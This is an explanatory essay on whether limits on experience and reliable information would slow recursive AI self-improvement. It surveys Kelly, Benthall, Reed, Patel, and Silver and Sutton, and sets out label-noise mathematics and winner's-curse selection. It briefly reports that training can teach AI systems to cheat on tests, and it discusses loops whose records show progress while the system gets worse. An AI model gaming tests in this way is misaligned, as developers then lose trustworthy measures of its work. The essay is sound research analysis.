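# Experience and reliable information as limits on self-improving AI

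## What a self-improving AI learns from

In recursive self-improvement, an artificial intelligence (AI) system helps build a more capable successor, which helps build the next, and so on. The intelligence explosion is the hypothesis that this process makes AI capability grow faster and faster until it far exceeds that of humans. Besides a clever designer, each round needs something for the new system to learn from and a way for its builders, human or machine, to tell whether the latest change was an improvement. Researchers disagree about whether either of these could run short and how much that would matter.

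### Good's argument

The hypothesis comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design still better machines. Good argued that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and human intelligence would fall far behind.

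The argument for self-improving AI depends mostly on the premise that designing a machine is mainly a matter of thinking, in which case a better thinker is a better designer and little else counts. If design is largely a matter of trying things and seeing what happens, a better thinker still has to wait for the results and interpret them correctly.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Toby Ord of Oxford describes a chain that Good left implicit, in which a first AI creates a second, the second creates a third, and each is better at AI research than the one before. Ord uses "recursive self-improvement" for any such chain, even if people still do almost all the work or the gains soon stop. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, uses the phrase more narrowly, for a system that designs and develops its own successor without human help. Recursive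 self-improvement has already begun by Ord's definition but not by Anthropic's.

A software intelligence explosion runs on better algorithms and data alone, with the stock of computer hardware roughly fixed. The research group Forethought explains in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that it could be especially fast because it would not have to wait for new chips to be manufactured. Forethought counts as software nearly everything that is not hardware: a model's architecture, the algorithm that trains it, the tools around it, and the techniques for obtaining good data. Data is therefore part of what has to improve. In the simulation behind Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, software progress depends on two inputs, research labour and computing power for experiments. Information from the world is not a separate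 input, because better data is treated as something that researchers make. Much of the dispute is about whether they can keep making it.

### One turn of the loop

*No Second Run* (SII and Xinxu AI, 2026) describes self-improvement as four repeated steps: propose a change, run it, measure the result, and update by keeping what scored higher and discarding the rest. The two organisations had just trained a language model from scratch in three months, with AI agents doing part of the work.

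For a language model, one turn involves several stages of training. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) documents these stages in unusual detail for six models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. In the first stage, pretraining, the model starts from scratch and learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text. The K2 Team trained its largest model on 15.1 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics, scientific literature and text in many languages, and then on about 1.9 trillion tokens chosen more carefully. The model gets most of its knowledge from this stage, and nearly all of that knowledge comes directly or indirectly from people, who wrote it down over many years for their own reasons. Some of what they wrote was wrong, and web text also includes jokes, advertisements and outdated science. Next-word prediction rewards a model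 for reproducing whatever is common in the text, whether or not it is true.

Some of the text is synthetic data, meaning training data produced by a model rather than recorded from people or the world. The K2 Team's pipelines generated roughly 10 trillion tokens of it for pretraining. Commercial developers use it too. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, the technical document for that model, lists synthetic data from other models alongside public internet text and public and private datasets. Synthetic text can restate a fact, spell out the reasoning behind it or set exercises on it. But it adds no new information about the world unless something outside the model checks it, and a model that rewrites a page containing a mistake repeats the mistake. Repeated training on the output of earlier models can also make a model's output less varied and less accurate, which is called model collapse.

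Reinforcement learning (RL), or practice by trial and error, comes next. In an RL environment, which is a simulated task, the model acts, an automatic procedure scores the outcome, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The scoring is done by a verifier, which is anything that decides whether an output is correct, such as a proof checker, a test suite, a human or another model. The K2 Team trained five specialist copies of its largest model this way, for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning and instruction following, and then merged them into one. An environment can provide information that nobody had written down, such as whether a program ran or crashed. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats interaction as a separate source, midway between existing text, from which a model can only select, and text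 that a model generates from its own parameters.

A training environment is only as good as its verifier. Jack Clark notes in his newsletter (*Automating AI Research*, 2026) that however hard developers try to write good tests, cheating is sometimes the best way to pass one, and training then teaches the AI to cheat. Machine-made environments also need heavy filtering. *Envs-FORGE* (2026) compared four ways of generating training tasks automatically, and each went through 194 to 210 task directories to produce 100 verified environments.

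Demonstrations can teach an AI what it hasn't learned from practice. When the K2 Team tested its merged model, it found weaknesses, such as unfamiliarity with some of the software that agents use to issue commands, and trained the model further on worked examples that targeted them. Where good examples don't exist, developers pay people to make them. OpenAI reportedly hired former investment bankers to build financial models as training material, according to Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026). An expert's demonstration provides concentrated outside information, but it also passes on the expert's habits and doesn't show whether a better method existed.

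Each round of self-improvement ends with evaluation and a choice of what to change next. Scores determine which data, algorithm and training tasks are kept, so an error here misdirects later work. The usual problem is that a score is only a measurable proxy for the real goal. SII and Xinxu AI point out that pretraining aims to produce a model with plenty of room to gain from later training, and no single score measures that room. A team can raise current scores by mixing in fine-tuning data too early, but this leaves the model less room to improve later. Averages can also mislead. In one of their pilot runs, the overall measure of how evenly the model spread work among its internal components looked normal, but AI agents examining the detailed readings found that layers 15 and 18 were badly out of balance.

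Each round starts from the last, so small errors can accumulate. Clark gives the example of an alignment technique (a method for making a system behave as its developers intend) that is 99.9% accurate in each generation. After *n* generations its accuracy is 0.999 to the power *n*, or about 95% after 50 generations and 61% after 500. This calculation assumes that no error is ever corrected, so it is more useful as an illustration of the danger than as a prediction. Accuracy would fall more slowly if the system caught some of its own mistakes, and faster if mistakes led to more mistakes.

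### Experience, reliability and kinds of shortage

Experience is information that a system gains by seeing the results of its own actions or those of others. A coding agent gains experience when it changes a line, runs the tests and gets an error message. Reliability is how accurately data, labels, rewards or test results reflect what people take them to show. According to Clark, about 6% of the validation labels in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs for testing image recognition, are wrong or ambiguous, so near the top of the scale a higher score does not necessarily mean better recognition. A system can have plenty of experience and still be badly informed, because a million practice runs against a broken test will reinforce the wrong behavior.

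Forethought distinguishes three kinds of data shortage, a distinction it credits to Herbie Bradley. In a shortage of quantity, a developer needs more of the same data, such as many more coding environments at a given level of difficulty. In a shortage of quality, the data cover the right skill but not at a high enough level. A developer might have many mediocre maths solutions but lack expert, step-by-step answers to hard problems. In a shortage of coverage, the skill or fact is missing altogether. For example, the data might not show how to operate the machines in a factory, and doubling the amount of web text might not help.

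How much data is enough depends on the learner's sample efficiency, which is how little data it needs to reach a given level of skill. A sufficiently efficient learner might pick up the factory job from a few weeks of watching, in which case a dataset that looks far too small today would be ample.

A shortage of information is different from a shortage of computing power, though the two can be confused. A rough test is whether more chips would solve the problem. A laboratory with a hundred promising training recipes and enough machines to try only three of them is short of computing power. It has enough data, since it can use the same data in every experiment, as Forethought observes. More chips would not help a laboratory that has idle machines but no record of how a factory runs, because it is short of information.

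The limits set by computing power and by information are hard to separate because computing power can produce some kinds of information. Models can use it to write synthetic text or play through environments. *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article in the news outlet Transformer, cites guesses that generating data takes around 20% of AI companies' computing. Expensive computing can also limit the feedback a project gets. A full pretraining run at the frontier takes hundreds of thousands of GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour). Most projects can afford only one such run, so most ideas about pretraining are never tested from start to finish.

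SII and Xinxu AI conclude that the self-improvement loop works only if trials take few enough resources to repeat many times and the measurement is reliable. They also hold that there is no reliable improvement without an outside signal, a strong claim that other researchers contest. More chips would make trials easier to repeat but would do little to fix a measurement that tracks the wrong thing.

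### The question in 2011 and now

The concern that information could limit self-improving AI is older than large language models. In 2011, after a workshop on intelligence explosions, the futurist Anders Sandberg asked an email list what would most limit how fast intelligence can amplify itself. He offered seven candidates: economic growth rates, the availability of investment, the gathering of empirical information (by experimenting and interacting with an environment), software complexity, hardware demand relative to supply, bandwidth, and delays due to the speed of light.

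In *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, Loosemore and Goertzel (2011) argued that nothing on Sandberg's list was likely to be a significant bottleneck. They were fairly guarded about experiments, granting that a self-improving machine would need to run some and that certain physical processes may be impossible to speed up. Nobody can fully know in advance which processes those are. They hoped that a cleverer experimenter would have less waiting to do. For example, a machine might not need to watch a silicon crystal grow if it could devise small, quick experiments instead. Neither the list nor their reply deals much with whether the information a machine gathers would be true.

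In 2011 the self-improvement loop was hypothetical. As of May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from the low single digits before the company released a preview of its coding agent in February 2025. The 80% counts lines that reached production, and it may be a little low, since Anthropic cannot trace every line and some of the remainder is auto-generated. It measures the volume of code, and how much this speeds up research is harder to determine. People at Anthropic still choose which problems matter, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach. They also review code, and their review has become a bottleneck as the quantity of code has grown.

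Views differ on how the need for experience and reliable information will affect self-improving AI. Some think experience of the world sets the pace of self-improvement and that faster thinking can't speed it up much. Others expect unreliable information to stall the self-improvement loop, because a system that can't tell improvements from errors will accumulate errors. A third group thinks data shortages slow the loop but don't stop it. They disagree about whether models can keep learning from model-generated data, how far automatic checks can replace outside feedback, and how little data a learner can get by with. They also disagree about whether existing data can teach AI research, how fast the world can supply new experience, and whether the resulting delay stays constant or grows with each round.

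## The view that experience of the world sets the pace

People who think that experience limits self-improving AI start from the claim that some facts can be learned only by observing the world, not by thinking alone.

### Facts that only experiment can supply

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, made this case in *Thinkism* (2008), a post on his blog, The Technium. "Thinkism" is his name for the belief that intelligence alone solves problems. He was replying to a scenario in which a smarter-than-human AI absorbs the internet's spare computing power within hours, learns to design proteins a few hours later, and emails orders to laboratories that make them. Two days after that, it has the parts of a tiny machine that can build better machines. Kelly wrote that "not much" would happen the day after such an AI appeared.

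His reason is that the published record lacks most of what the AI would need to know. Reading every paper on ageing would not reveal how cells age, because the papers do not contain enough of the right data. Experiments on living things take days, months or years because a cell's metabolism can't be sped up. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Simulations help less than they seem to, because someone has to check them against real cells, which is slow.

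Kelly (2017), in *The AI Cargo Cult*, added that a simulation can run faster than the thing it simulates only by leaving something out. A model of every molecule in a human body would run more slowly than the body. This is probably true, but it proves less than Kelly wants. An astronomer's model of the solar system leaves out nearly everything about the planets and still predicts their positions centuries ahead. The hard part is knowing what to leave out, which people usually learn by observation.

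*Think Twice* (2013), a reply to Kelly's first essay, argues that people make poor use of the information they already have. The Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had everything they needed to make a hot-air balloon, yet the first recorded flight was in 1783. Lenses are at least 2,700 years old, but nobody used them to discover cells until the 17th century. In one study, half the participants recognised Napoleon in a portrait of 6 by 7 pixels, or about 168 bits of information. On this view, a higher intelligence might learn as much from ten experiments as a lesser one does from a thousand, and it could also make the experiments smaller and faster and run them in parallel.

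The balloon is a good example, because the ancients lacked an idea rather than a fact. The other two examples are weaker. People recognise Napoleon from 168 bits because the pixels only have to pick him out from faces they already know. A cleverer Assyrian might have built a microscope, but nobody could have deduced what it would show. Existing data probably contain a good deal that people have missed, though nobody knows how much. Kelly's claim holds for whatever the data do not contain.

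Kelly concedes that he sees nothing in nature that rules out machines as smart as people, and he thinks smarter ones are probable. In his view, they would speed up science and ask questions that no human would ask. In 2017 he acknowledged that he could be wrong and that the chance of some kind of AI singularity was above zero. In *Three Modes of Cognition*, Kelly (2026) grants that language models have far more book knowledge than humans, but he thinks they still lack a dependable sense of how physical things behave and the ability to keep learning from their mistakes.

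Kelly's examples, ageing and particle physics, are problems a superintelligence might work on, whereas the intelligence explosion is about how a system becomes superintelligent. Kelly addressed this in 2017, arguing that inventing a better mind also takes experiments, data and trial and error, and that nobody has shown that thinking about intelligence is enough to produce more of it. That seems right, but experiments on learning algorithms run on computers and don't have to wait for biological processes such as cell division. More chips would shorten most of the wait. To show that the *world* sets the pace of self-improvement, someone has to explain why a system can't get much smarter by working on its own software.

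### What a predictor can improve by itself

Sebastian Benthall of the University of California, Berkeley, attempted this explanation in *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2015), a reply to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* describes how a machine might improve itself explosively. Bostrom calls a system's resistance to being made more intelligent its "recalcitrance", and he expects machines to have little of it. Benthall thought "intelligence" too vague to settle the matter, so he focused on prediction, a component of intelligence that statisticians understand well. Hacking involves predicting how computer networks will behave, and manipulation involves predicting how people will. If becoming more intelligent in some domain includes predicting it better, and prediction is very hard to improve, then a system can't explode in intelligence on its own.

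Benthall models the predictor with Bayes' rule:

P(H|D) = P(D|H) × P(H) / P(D)

Here H is a hypothesis and D is the data. P(H), the prior, is how probable the predictor thinks the hypothesis is before seeing the data. P(D|H) is how probable the data would be if the hypothesis were true, and P(D) is the average of that probability over all the hypotheses, weighted by their priors. The result, P(H|D), is how probable the predictor should think the hypothesis is after seeing the data.

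Suppose a predictor starts with a 20% probability that a machine is worn out. An alarm goes off on 90% of worn machines and 30% of good ones. After one alarm, the probability that this machine is worn is 0.9 × 0.2 / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8), or about 43%. Once the predictor has calculated this correctly, repeating the calculation or doing it faster won't improve the estimate. A second, independent alarm would raise it to about 69%.

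Benthall finds four things that a predictor could improve, and asks how far each could go.

| What could improve | Ceiling | Recalcitrance |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the calculation | A perfect update | Infinite at the ceiling |
| Speed of the calculation | The limit of the hardware | Infinite at the ceiling |
| The prior | The true prior | Infinite, because the system cannot alter it |
| The data | None | Unknown |

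Many programs only approximate Bayes' rule, so a system could improve its approximation, with exact inference as the upper limit. It could also find faster algorithms until it reached the limit of its hardware. The prior, by contrast, is by definition whatever the agent believes independently of outside data, so any change made without data is a guess. If the agent uses data to change its beliefs, it is updating the prior in the ordinary way.

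That leaves data, which have no ceiling. But a system can't get more data on its own, because it has to interact with whatever it is trying to predict. The data also have to be informative, since even a flawless update can make predictions worse if the sample is biased. Suppose that whoever forwards the readings in the example passes on only the alarms. The second alarm then adds no information, and a predictor that treats it as independent evidence will be too confident that the machine is worn.

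Benthall concludes that a system trying to predict better would mainly need faster hardware and better data, and that rewriting its own code supplies neither. He says his argument is not decisive. He grants that statisticians could reasonably object to how he formulates prediction, and he leaves open how hard it is to get better data, because that depends on the agent's surroundings.

Benthall's limit constrains a system only when the system is close to it, and the phrase "infinite at the ceiling" doesn't indicate how much a system can improve before it gets there. If a system extracts a thousandth of what its data could support, it can improve a great deal before the limit matters. People learn many skills from far less data than language models use, which suggests that today's models are far from that limit.

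The point about priors is true by definition, but it describes a single update. Real systems learn through many updates, and the result of each becomes the prior for the next. A model that has read about thousands of kinds of machine will have sensible expectations about a new one. The information did come from outside, as Benthall says, but it may have arrived long ago. A developer can also improve the prior, in a practical sense, by comparing several learning algorithms on old data and keeping the best, because every algorithm learns some patterns more easily than others.

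Benthall's model also leaves out problems where all the information is available and accurate from the start, such as proving a theorem or analyzing a chess position. These problems matter a great deal for AI. An ideal Bayesian reasoner already knows every mathematical theorem, since theorems follow from its assumptions, but no real machine does. A real machine has to work out the answer, and its success depends entirely on calculating accurately and quickly. On such problems, the two kinds of improvement that Benthall treats as soon exhausted can continue for a very long time.

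The argument still supports an upper bound. A system cut off from new data cannot learn facts on which its existing data have no bearing, however cleverly it rewrites itself. That bound might be low or extremely high. Few people now expect an AI to be cut off in this way, and one that can run programs, send emails and order laboratory work can collect new data. The outcome depends on the one entry marked "unknown" in Benthall's table.

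### Tasks that nobody has recorded

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Tom Reed (2026) gives reasons to think that the missing data are hard to get. He accepts that AI may soon automate AI research, but doubts that systems improving themselves inside a data centre would quickly become superhuman at everything else. He argues that skill comes from practice, that practice requires real problems, and that for most tasks the only source of these problems is slow, expensive contact with the world.

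Reed cites the unevenness of AI abilities as evidence that practice at one task does not carry over freely to others. He points to models that outscored Stanford law graduates on the bar exam but could not come close to practising law and lost at tic-tac-toe. He also cites Mechanize, a company that sells RL environments, which says one engineer spends a week building each environment to fix one observed failure in a leading model. If practice carried over freely, developers would have much less reason to buy these fixes one at a time.

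Existing data can't supply this practice for most kinds of work. Programming is an exception, because programmers have left a huge record of their code, the changes to it and the tests it passed or failed. For most other work, the internet has descriptions, advice and commentary but no record of the steps. Reed remarks that raising venture capital and negotiating with the Houthis have no equivalent of GitHub, the site where programmers share their code. He compares the usual training of language models to training a chess program on chess commentary instead of games. For example, he finds that Claude writes persuasively about strategy in the card game Dominion but is not a strong player. Its training rewarded advice that looks good, whether or not following it wins games.

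Reed imagines AI companies with today's talent and computing power in a world where the internet had never existed. He guesses that getting their models to write code would take tens of billions of hours of human labour. He thinks most occupations are in that position now, with too little data covering the work they involve.

The usual reply is that better algorithms will learn from less data. Reed's main objection is that even a thousandfold gain in efficiency doesn't help a learner that has no relevant data. He also doubts that the industry has much of a record of making algorithms learn from less. He cites the researchers Anson Ho and Beren Millidge, who credit much of the gain in efficiency to better data rather than better algorithms.

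"Nothing" is too strong, though. A medical student who has read about an operation can't perform it, but will learn it faster than someone who has read nothing. Records can also appear quickly when somebody decides to make them. Driving was largely unrecorded until Tesla put cameras in its customers' cars, and Kelly notes that the company trained its driving system on billions of hours of video from them. Recording that video did not require an AI driver, but it did require many cars on real roads.

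Reed's most distinctive argument concerns facts that do not exist yet. He calls it Hayekian, after the economist Friedrich Hayek, but notes that Ludwig von Mises made the point earlier. A market's information comes from millions of people revealing what they want by what they do. There is no fact about whether customers will buy a new kind of product until they encounter it and choose. A simulated market can't supply the answer, because the simulator would already need to know their preferences.

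Reed illustrates this with Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about twelve hours. He spends weeks planning before each game, and his plans are useless within about five minutes, once the other players start making moves. He also cites Herbie Bradley's point that putting AI to work may change which tasks the economy needs, which would make data from before the change out of date.

This argument is harder to answer than the one about missing records, because recording more in the past would not have helped. But the limit is a matter of degree, since shops predict next month's sales fairly well from last month's, and most preferences are not new. It also has little bearing on many technical skills, as a system can learn to train better language models without knowing what people will pay for lunch. The argument therefore supports a limit on how broad a self-improving system's abilities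 can become inside a data centre, but gives much less reason to expect a limit on how good it can get at AI research.

Reed mostly agrees. He makes an exception for coding, and for some legal, marketing and communications work, where an AI company can learn by being its own customer. He accepts that a company could recreate parts of the economy itself, for example by building factories and having the workers wear cameras, though this would be slow and costly. He thinks superintelligence is possible and does not expect the world to look normal in fifty years. He calls his own claims bombastic, says his view of the companies' data is partly a guess, and warns that he would like his conclusion to be true.

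The exception for coding is important because AI research consists largely of writing and running code. Reed's argument therefore leaves room for an intelligence explosion in that field. The resulting AIs might be extraordinary researchers but mediocre negotiators, at least until they gained experience of negotiating. Reed also worries that isolated researchers would improve their test scores without improving real skills.

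### Learning on the job in many copies

Isolated AI researchers might not need to master every job in advance if they could invent a learner that picks up any job within days of starting it. Reed doubts that they could tell a good learner from a poor one without a varied set of real problems to test them on. Old datasets, games and software projects would provide some variety, though, and he does not show that it would be too little.

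The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel thinks that such a learner will come, and that the result could be explosive even if experience of the world remains the limit. In a 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, he attributes the modest economic use of language models to their lack of continual learning, the ability to keep learning from work after training. A child learns the saxophone by blowing, listening and adjusting. If each student instead got one attempt and then left written notes for the next, no notes would let a beginner play Charlie Parker. But notes are roughly all a user can give a language model, which loses what it picked up once the session ends.

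If continual learning worked, copies of one model could take jobs throughout the economy, learn each job as people do, and combine what they had learned. Patel calls this a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion". The model would in effect be learning every job at once, and might become superintelligent without any further improvement in its algorithms. In one year, ten thousand copies would gain ten thousand years of experience between them. They would still face the slow world Kelly describes, where a project that takes five years to succeed or fail still takes five years, but they could watch a great many such projects at the same time.

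*Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025) describes one way this might work, which it credits to Millidge. Specialised agents would do jobs, then bring what they learned back to a central model, which would absorb it in batches. Patel also quotes the researcher Steven Byrnes, who points out that highly skilled immigrants fit into an unfamiliar economy almost immediately, and that a human-level AI could do the same. This is a good reply to Reed's point about having no data. The immigrant has no record of the new job either, but starts getting data on the first morning, and from then on sample efficiency matters enormously. The learning still takes place at work, as Reed says it must.

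Patel is sceptical of the plan to automate AI research first and let the automated researchers solve continual learning, because he finds it implausible that systems without a child's ability to learn would discover how to build it. That objection seems weak, since people often build things that can do what they cannot, as aircraft engineers do. He also observes that AI companies pay to teach their models to use Excel and make slides, skills an automated researcher does not need, and infers that the companies don't expect models to learn on the job soon. That may be right, but he acknowledges that it can also be more efficient to teach a common tool once than to have every copy learn it separately.

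Two replies to his first essay dispute the order of events. In one, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027* argues that automated research would speed up progress enough to bring an advance one might expect in 2032 forward to 2028. In the other, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that AIs and people differ only in how well they learn, not in kind. Current AIs are worse than people at judging their own work and learn less from each attempt, but they are improving at both. Greenblatt expects AI research to be fully automated before AIs match the best humans at learning efficiently on the job. If he is right, the software loop runs first and broad experience comes later. Leaders of AI laboratories also disagree. According to Transformer, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever shares Patel's view of the problem, while Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei has been more optimistic.

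Zvi raises a different objection in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*. He argues that models that never learned on the job would still transform the economy as people reorganized their work around them. But this objection is about AI's economic effects and leaves open what would make the models smarter.

Patel concedes that learning from deployment probably has diminishing returns. The first thousand AI consultants learn a great deal, the next thousand learn less, and the millionth may see nothing important that the others missed. In December 2025 he thought human-level continual learning could take another five to ten years. He expected it to arrive in stages that rivals would quickly copy, so no company would get far ahead.

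By August 2026 he saw more advantage in leading. The Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* still places continual learning in the future, but argues that once it works, the best model will attract the most useful work and improve fastest from it. Companies would then want to release models early. Anthropic used its Mythos model internally for about four months before releasing it in June, and under continual learning that delay would mean giving up four months of experience. This view is hard to reconcile with his earlier one, because if the millionth consultant learns almost nothing, a rival with a hundred thousand consultants can't be far behind.

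### Agents that gather their own experience

Two leading figures in reinforcement learning accept much of this and are excited by it. David Silver led the work on AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, and Richard Sutton co-wrote the field's standard textbook. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that AI companies have used up most of the human data that could improve a strong system, or soon will, and that those data don't contain new theorems and inventions. An agent can go further by acting and learning from what happens, and its data improve as it does, because a stronger agent attempts harder things. They say that an agent soon outgrows any fixed method of making synthetic data for it.

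Their main example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program. It started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs that mathematicians had written over many years, then generated a hundred million more by working with a formal proving system. It became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

Silver and Sutton want to extend this approach to the rest of life. Agents would learn continuously over months or years, and would operate computers, telescopes and laboratory robots. They would also learn from grounded rewards, which measure an action's consequences rather than an expert's opinion of it. For example, a cake recipe would be judged by people who ate the cake, not by an expert who had only read the recipe. An agent that learns only from the expert can never discover a recipe that the expert underrates. Similarly, a system trained on human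 reasoning from 300 years ago might have treated every physical problem in Newtonian terms. People got past Newton by making hypotheses and testing them.

Silver and Sutton disagree with Reed mostly about how hard experience is to get. Reed pictures AI companies entering one industry after another and persuading customers to share their data. Silver and Sutton expect experience to be plentiful once agents can act in the world, because the world is full of measurements such as sales, exam results, heart rates and energy use. Each view fits some kinds of work. A shop gets sales figures every day, but the founders of a company may wait years to learn whether they chose the right investors.

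So far, the evidence for Silver and Sutton's optimism comes from areas where experience is unusually easy to get. A proof checker runs at computer speed, and any proof it accepts is valid. Their health assistant and language tutor are proposals without results, and exam scores are only a proxy for knowing Spanish. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier reinforcement learning programs mastered Go, poker and StarCraft II but did not progress from simulations with clear rewards to open-ended problems in the real world. That history supports Reed's view. Silver and Sutton reply that this progress is now possible because newer agents can operate computers as people do and reason about open-ended problems.

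Silver has since founded a laboratory, Ineffable Intelligence, to take the idea further than AlphaProof, which began with human proofs. Its investors Huang and Lin, in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, describe the goal as a "superlearner" that discovers all knowledge, from basic movement to intellectual breakthroughs, through its own experience and without pretraining.

Silver and Sutton are optimistic, but they grant Kelly's original point. Learning from physical experience takes as long as the physical events do, and trials of a new drug can't be finished overnight. They suggest that this "may provide a natural brake" on AI self-improvement. The brake would be strong in medicine, where researchers have to wait to see how patients respond, and weak in mathematics and much of programming, where a computer can return the result.

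## The view that unreliable information stalls the loop

In programming and AI research, a system can gain experience quickly because a computer can return a result in a second. Some researchers still expect self-improvement to falter there, because the result may not mean what the system's builders think it means. If the system accepts a harmful change as an improvement, the altered system will then propose and judge the next change.

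Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, call unreliable internal feedback the primary bottleneck in today's self-improving language models. They cite work from 2023 and 2024 in which models that revised their own answers stopped improving after a few rounds, or got worse, unless an outside source showed which answers were right. Those models are old now, but the argument applies to any learner. The damage from bad information depends on the kind of error.

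### Random and systematic error

Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, imagine a customs official who learns to recognise smugglers by searching every traveller for a while. Each search produces a label, "smuggler" or "not a smuggler", which is wrong with probability η, independently of the others. The official then picks the candidate rule that disagrees with the fewest labels.

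Suppose a rule misjudges a share R of travellers. It disagrees with a label when the rule is wrong and the label right, or when the label is wrong and the rule right. Its expected rate of disagreement is therefore

(1 − η)R + η(1 − R) = η + (1 − 2η)R

If a share η of the labels is wrong at random, a perfect rule disagrees with that share of them, and worse rules disagree with more as long as η is below one half. The errors therefore don't change the ranking of the rules, but they shrink the gaps between their scores by a factor of 1 − 2η. The number of examples needed to tell two scores apart grows with the inverse square of the gap, or as 1/(1 − 2η)². That is about 1.6 times as much data when 10% of labels are wrong, 25 times at 40%, and 2,500 times at 49%, while at 50% the labels contain no information.

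Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, gives a sufficient number of examples, m:

m ≥ 2 ln(2N/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2η)²)

N is the number of candidate rules, ε is the error rate the learner will tolerate, and δ is the acceptable chance of failure. Angluin and Laird's official wants to be 98% sure of judging at least 80% of travellers correctly. With a thousand candidate rules, that takes about 900 searches if 10% of the labels are wrong and about 14,400 if 40% are. The formula's dependence on the noise rate can't be improved much, according to *Randomized Hypotheses and Minimum Disagreement Hypothesis for Learning with Noise*.

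Plentiful data can therefore make up for very bad labels if the errors are independent. But suppose the officials never open violin cases. They will label every smuggler with a violin as honest, and a million more searches will only increase the learner's confidence that violinists are honest. Averaging cancels out independent errors, but it can't remove a systematic error, which biases the labels in the same direction every time.

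Michael Kearns and Ming Li proved an extreme version of this, which Diochnos restates. An adversary replaces a random share η of the examples with anything it likes. No algorithm can guarantee an error rate below ε once η reaches ε/(1 + ε), however many examples it is given. The proof uses two rules that agree except on one rare case, which makes up a share ε of the total. The adversary presents this case with the wrong label as often as it appears with the right one, so the data look the same whichever rule is true. Corrupting about 1% of the examples can therefore prevent a learner from reaching 99% accuracy, although it could tolerate 40% random errors.

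A blind spot in an ordinary grader has an effect similar to an adversary's, because it concentrates the errors on one sort of case. This concentration seems to matter more than whether the errors are malicious. Diochnos shows that an adversary who can flip labels only at randomly selected moments makes learning no harder than random errors do, because most labels for each kind of case remain correct. Experiments with another of Angluin's algorithms, which infers how a simple machine sorts strings of letters, fit this pattern. *Analyzing Robustness of Angluin's L\* Algorithm in Presence of Noise* (2023) reports that the algorithm did well when a random process caused the errors and poorly when the errors had a structure.

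### Picking a winner from noisy results

Even random error causes trouble when a system uses scores to choose between changes. Suppose an AI proposes 1,000 changes to its training recipe. Their true effects follow a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1 points. The test adds a random error with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the AI keeps whichever change scores highest.

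The highest of 1,000 draws from a bell curve is, on average, about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. If s is the standard deviation of the true effects and e that of the test errors, then on average

apparent gain = 3.24 × √(s² + e²)

true gain = apparent gain × s² / (s² + e²)

The fraction in the second formula is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the changes. Here it is about 1%, so the winner, which appears to gain about 3.3 points, truly gains about 0.03.

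| Test noise (points) | Apparent gain of the winner | True gain of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.26 | 0.03 |
| 0.3 | 1.02 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.46 | 0.23 |
| 0 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

As the test gets better, the apparent gain falls and the true gain rises, so a laboratory that preferred whichever test showed the most progress would pick the worst one. Generating more ideas doesn't help much. With a million ideas instead of a thousand, and noise of 1 point, the top-scoring one appears to gain 4.9 points but actually gains 0.05.

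Over 100 generations with noise of 1 point, the recorded gains add up to about 326 points and the true gains to about 3. With noise of 0.1, the true gains add up to about 23. The contrast is sharper if the average proposal is harmful, as one might expect of changes to a system that already works well. If the average effect is −0.1 points and the noise is 1, the winner appears to gain about 3.2 points in each generation but actually loses 0.07. Over 100 generations, the system gets about 7 points worse while its records show uninterrupted progress. With noise of 0.1, the same proposals yield a true gain of 0.13 points per generation.

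A system that has mostly accumulated changes that scored well by luck is little better at producing a successor, so its progress would not speed up. It would slow as the large improvements ran out. When noise dominates, the true gain is roughly proportional to s², where s is the spread of true effects, so halving s cuts the gain to a quarter.

In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), Litao Hu of Meta and Yutong Tang of Microsoft tested this kind of selection on language models that rewrite their own instructions. Qwen models looked at the current instruction and four failures, then wrote four new versions. The loop kept the best one if it beat the current instruction on a small test. Hu and Tang then checked the results on 600 questions the loop had never used. After the first rewrite, only 4% to 39% of proposals were real improvements, depending on the model and task.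 When the loop's own test had 16 questions, its final score overstated accuracy by 13 to 20 points. With 256 questions, it overstated accuracy by 1 to 5 points.

The loops did not steadily get worse, though. Hu and Tang saw a decline in some exploratory runs, but it didn't recur in the study they had registered in advance. A likely reason is that the loop reuses the same questions. Once an instruction gets a lucky score on them, a new instruction has to beat that inflated score, so the loop makes few further changes and would stall rather than decline. Hu and Tang call this lock-in, though they have not isolated it as the cause. Larger tests led to better instructions in a question-sorting task but not in school mathematics, so inaccurate measurement is not always what limits a loop. These were fairly small models editing a prompt, and the numbers probably don't carry over to a laboratory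 training a new model.

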